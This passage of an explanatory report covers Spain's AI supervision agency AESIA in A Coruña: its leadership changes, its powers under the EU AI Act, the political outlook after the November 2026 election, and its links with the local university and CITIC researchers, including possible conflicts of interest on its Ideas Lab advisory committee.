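Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, presided over the first governing council, whose members eSmartCity (2023) reported in December 2023. The founding decree called for the council to appoint a director at its first session. Ignasi Belda was appointed in June 2024, and a new secretary of state, María Teresa Ledo Turiel, signed the announcement in BOE (2024). Alberto Gago succeeded Belda in December 2025 and was still in charge in September 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026). The agency has had at least two presidents and two directors in its first three years.

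AESIA's institutional description doesn't give the agency's current staff total to compare with the forty or so first planned. That total would reveal little without the number of inspectors.

The decree gave August 2023 as the expected date for the city to hand over La Terraza, but the city did not agree to do so until about ten months later. The first staff started work in their temporary building almost eighteen months after the decree.

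AESIA's visible work so far is mostly guidance. The decree provided for practical guides to help companies meet the EU's requirements, along with test environments for developers of high-risk and general-purpose systems. The ministry called the sandbox a satisfactory experience in May 2026 and stressed that Spain had set it up before the EU required one. In September 2026, before Spain had passed its own rules on penalties, AESIA received civil servants from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña to advise them on applying the AI Act, as part of a European project that Código Cero describes.

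### After the November election

The conservative People's Party (PP) won the general election of 29 November 2026. With nearly 90% of the vote counted, it had 133 seats, enough for an absolute majority with Vox, a party further to the right (Europa Press, *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox*, 2026). The new parliament meets on 23 December (El Plural, *Plazos a tener en cuenta*, 2026), and the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, could become prime minister in late January (Malagón, *El calendario de Feijóo hasta la investidura*, 2026).

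Nobody has reported a change at AESIA since the vote. Sánchez's government stays on as a caretaker until a new prime minister takes office. Spanish law bars a caretaker government from sending bills to parliament, so his government cannot revive the AI bill.

The next government will appoint its own secretary of state for AI, or give the post's duties to someone else. If the present statute stays in force, the new secretary of state will become president of AESIA and can propose replacing Gago. The PP's plans for the agency are not known. A PP government could not leave Spain without a supervisor, because the AI Act requires one. Moving the agency would also be awkward, because the statute requires any change of seat to go through the 2022 competition procedure, although a government could amend that rule by decree. The PP's regional governments in Galicia and Andalusia were also on opposite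 sides over the choice of city.

### What she asks for and what AESIA can enforce

Alonso Betanzos has addressed her demands to regulation in general and not to AESIA. They match its powers unevenly.

Alonso Betanzos wants rules that bind companies, and the AI Act provides them. But she worries most about large American companies, and the Commission supervises the general-purpose models that several of them sell. AESIA has the narrower role of examining how companies use AI in particular products in Spain, including products from those American companies. She also wants ethics to govern companies' research, but the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so AESIA will usually become involved after companies have made the research decisions she has in mind.

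Her call for AI without bias fits the agency's mission best. The statute mentions discrimination repeatedly and directs AESIA to promote impact assessments that can detect it. Until the postponed rules apply, AESIA can recommend such an assessment to the maker of a hiring program but cannot use those rules to require one. Once they apply, inspectors will still need an agreed way to measure unfairness.

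AESIA can act on privacy only where the AI Act forbids or restricts a practice. The AEPD enforces the general rules on personal data and already applies them to AI, as the September warning shows.

Democratic access is the demand that AESIA has the least power to enforce. The agency can offer training, advice and places to test systems, which may help people and small companies use AI. But the AI Act gives nobody a right to affordable AI, so AESIA cannot punish a company for charging too much or serving only those who can pay.

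## The agency's ties with the University of A Coruña and CITIC

AESIA needs people who know how to test whether a hiring program is unfair, and some of them work in the same city. The University of A Coruña (UDC) founded CITIC in 2008. According to CITIC's *Memoria de actividades 2022*, the centre had 274 researchers by 2022, working in AI, data science, high-performance computing, networks and cybersecurity. That is nearly seven times the staff of about forty first planned for AESIA.

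### What a supervisor could use

LIDIA, the laboratory Alonso Betanzos coordinates, works on explaining a model's decisions. AESIA can demand a company's documentation and training data, but these may not show why a model ranked one applicant above another. Explanation methods estimate how much each item in a CV contributed to the score. If career breaks lower the score sharply, and most applicants with career breaks are women, an inspector has found a possible source of discrimination. These are only estimates and a company could dispute them, so the agency would need specialists to defend them.

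The laboratory also works on measuring energy use, most concretely in ALLOCATE, a project to improve city services with AI. A Coruña's city council coordinates the project, and the EU pays more than €4.4 million of the roughly €5.5 million budget. Between October 2025 and March 2029, ten small companies and start-ups are to test AI for cycling, waste collection and the handling of municipal incidents. LIDIA's main technical task is to design a method for measuring the energy used by the computing equipment and the companies' programs. It will also train the companies in green AI, according to CITIC's *UDC participates in the ALLOCATE project* (2025).

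A common method matters because energy figures depend on what people count. One company might include only the processors that run its program, while another adds the cooling and the energy used to train the model. AESIA is not a partner in ALLOCATE, but it could recommend such a method in its guidance on energy-efficient AI. It would have less use for the method in enforcement, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models document their energy use.

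### The director's visit in November 2025

Ignasi Belda, then AESIA's director, visited CITIC on 10 November 2025, where the rector and the centre's managers received him. Alonso Betanzos presented her work on responsible AI, and her colleague Francisco Bellas spoke about its use in education. CITIC noted that the visit was one stop on a tour of Spain's main technology institutions, so it is not evidence of special treatment for the local university.

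Belda said that AESIA was preparing an ambitious public awareness and training plan. Manuel González Penedo, CITIC's director, cited the centre's experience with young people, older adults and small companies, and said the two bodies could explore working together on outreach. They set no date or budget, and Belda left his post the following month.

The government's deputy delegate in A Coruña, Julio Abalde, also attended. In 2022 he had chaired CITIC's governing council, on which the city's mayor also sat. The people who represent the university, the city and the government in their dealings with each other have often worked together before.

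### The Ideas Lab

AESIA launched its Ideas Lab in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026) lists four themes for the first year:

- women's image and dignity, including manipulated images and gender bias
- disinformation, including deepfakes and automated propaganda
- children's safety online
- the labour market, including the balance between productivity and social protection

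Working groups on women and disinformation were to start on the day of the launch, according to AESIA's *The Laboratory*. In each group, a director and co-director lead the drafting, specialists contribute, and a rapporteur prepares the document. The groups also draw on public meetings. Their reports are meant to recommend policies and point out where the law needs to change.

An advisory committee guides this work and proposes the specialists. AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* names 27 members, slightly fewer than the thirty or so the ministry announced:

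| Sector | Members | Permitted number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 9 | 8 to 15 | Alonso Betanzos, Verónica Bolón Canedo, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity |
| Public | 6 | Up to 9 | AEPD, OECD, UNESCO |
| Business | 5 | Up to 7 | The employers' confederation CEOE, the technology association DigitalES |
| Social | 7 | Up to 7 | The unions CCOO and UGT, the consumer group CECU |

The UDC therefore has two of the 27 seats. Bolón Canedo, like Alonso Betanzos, works at CITIC and specialises in green algorithms. The chair is Senén Barro, who directs CiTIUS, an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela. One of the vice-chairs is Francisco Herrera, the Granada professor who helped register the city's rival bid for the agency.

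According to the official biographies published by La Moncloa (2026), Alonso Betanzos belonged to the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence until 2025 and now sits on the Spanish research ethics committee. The Advisory Council helps to propose the outside expert on AESIA's governing council, so she no longer has that indirect say in how the agency is run.

The full committee must meet at least once a year, and its reports are not binding. Members serve for one year. They can also write "strategic analysis notes" on subjects of their choice, but the Lab's management has the final say on these, according to AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio* (2026).

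The Lab's visible activity since the launch consists of public meetings. La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (2026) announced one in the Galician city of Lugo for 6 November. The meeting was for people with no background in AI, and its programme included basic concepts, advice on spotting fake content, and a debate. AESIA said it would use the public's opinions in the Lab's reports. The Lab does not appear to have published any report in its first eight months. The university describes its role in the Lab as active but gives no example of what its two researchers have contributed.

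### The meeting of September 2026

Alberto Gago, Belda's successor, met the UDC's rector, Ricardo Cao, on 28 September 2026. Two vice-rectors joined them, including Laura Castro, who had just taken charge of digital strategy and AI. They discussed joint work on AI literacy, specialised training and the safe use of AI. Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026) says the two institutions will carry out these initiatives together but names no course, start date, budget or signed agreement.

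Gago said that AESIA owed the university "a deep debt of gratitude" and called its support, commitment and leadership fundamental to bringing the agency to A Coruña. CITIC had already described itself, in its 2022 report, as one of the key players behind the Galician bid. The government's order of that year does give weight to the university's degrees and research. But Gago became director three years after the decision and was speaking as the university's guest, so his thanks add little to that evidence.

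Cao replied that the university shared AESIA's commitment to AI that respects people's rights. He saw the collaboration as an opportunity to strengthen A Coruña's position in AI research and innovation.

### Agreements, money and staff

There is no sign that these contacts have led to a signed agreement between AESIA and the UDC. State bodies must publish their formal agreements in the official gazette, and two from 2026 show what such an agreement might contain.

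AESIA signed the first of these agreements with the Women's Institute, a state equality body, on 4 March. BOE's *Resolución de 10 de abril de 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreement, which runs for up to four years. The institute can co-lead working groups in the Ideas Lab and advise AESIA on discrimination in particular systems. Neither side pays the other, both must keep information confidential, and each keeps its own decision-making powers.

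The second agreement is between the UDC and the Madrid-based data protection agency, the AEPD, for a course on data protection in companies and other organisations. The AEPD directs the teaching and pays up to €5,000 of the costs that student fees do not cover, according to BOE's *Resolución de 15 de julio de 2026* (2026). The UDC apparently has no funded agreement with AESIA, although both are in A Coruña.

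AESIA's local money comes from the city council. Concello da Coruña's *Convenio entre el Ayuntamiento de A Coruña y la Agencia Española* (2026), an unsigned text from August, provides €10,000 for employees who moved to the city and their families. This carries out a promise in the 2022 bid, and in 2024 the council committed to renewing the support every year. AESIA would have to account for the money and display the city's logo. AESIA might one day have to inspect one of the council's AI systems, but €10,000 is too little to give the city much influence.

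There is also no sign of shared staff or a scheme for placing UDC students at the agency. La Voz de Galicia reports that the members of the Ideas Lab are unpaid. They therefore don't depend on AESIA for income, but they keep their other jobs and the interests that come with them.

### Expert advice and independence

AESIA has good reason to want these experts nearby, as it is too small to employ a specialist in every kind of system it may have to examine. CITIC's researchers could train inspectors or check whether a test for bias is sound, and the university's graduates are potential recruits. A researcher in Granada or Madrid could do much of this too, so the location helps mainly with training and recruitment.

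The risk is that AESIA may have to supervise its advisers' employers or funders, including the university itself. Bolón Canedo's research includes the automatic marking of exams, and the AI Act treats software that grades students as high-risk. The research is largely exempt, but if the UDC used such a program on its own students, AESIA would probably have to supervise that use once the postponed rules apply.

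CITIC also had more than sixty contracts with companies and institutions in 2022, and over 65% of them involved no grant. Bolón Canedo directs a university chair in green algorithms that the clothing group Inditex funds with the ministry to which AESIA reports. The chair is a legitimate way to pay for research, but its director should not advise AESIA on a case about Inditex's hiring software. Barro has founded two technology companies, so similar questions could arise for him.

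Employers' groups and unions have more obvious interests. CEOE represents companies that will have to pay to make their AI systems comply, and CCOO and UGT represent workers whom those systems will assess. The working group on the labour market will deal with that conflict. Having both sides on the committee is a reasonable safeguard, and readers can allow for a member's interests more easily when the member openly represents a group than when they assume the member is a neutral expert.

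However, the division into sectors understates the business presence. Ana García Robles holds a public-sector seat as the United Nations representative, but according to her official biography, her main role is secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, an industry-driven organisation.

The advisers don't decide cases, which is where these interests would matter most. The Lab deals with broad social questions, and AESIA can ignore its reports. The UDC also has little control over the committee, since it holds only two of the 27 seats and the chair and vice-chair come from Santiago and Granada.

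The advisers could have more influence over general standards. If AESIA recommended a way of measuring energy use or fairness that LIDIA had designed, companies that had already worked with the laboratory would find it easier to comply, and the laboratory would gain prestige and perhaps contracts. The method might still be the best available, but AESIA would need someone without a stake in it to confirm that. Nothing suggests that AESIA has made such a recommendation.

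#### The rules and the replies

AESIA's *Advisory Committee* commits the members to "independence, rigor, and transparency". The published summary of the committee's rules includes no requirement that members declare their interests and no guidance on when they should withdraw from a discussion. The full rules may include both. Spanish administrative law requires officials to stand aside from cases in which they have a personal interest, which helps protect inspections and fines from bias. That rule is much harder to apply to a general report on AI at work, which affects almost every employer and union in the country. If every report listed each member's funders and business interests, readers could judge the members' independence for themselves.

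The existing rules give AESIA more control over its advisers than the advisers have over AESIA. Seven people from the agency and other state bodies manage the Lab, led by AESIA's president, María González Veracruz. A member who wanted to publish a note criticising the agency's enforcement would need approval from this team, which includes the agency's director. The first one-year terms end around April 2027. By then, the government formed after the early election of November 2026 may have replaced AESIA's president.

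Those involved have said little in public about the risk to independence. CiTIUS quotes Barro as saying that the committee provides "the human and humanistic perspective" needed for trustworthy AI, but the quoted remark does not address conflicts of interest. The UDC presents its researchers' seats as proof of its standing in the debate on AI. Alonso Betanzos is not known to have commented.

In October 2026 Gago told companies that regulation "must become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation", according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026). An agency can help companies follow the law and still punish those that break it. But AESIA has no public record of sanctions yet, so companies have seen much more of its help than of its willingness to penalise them.
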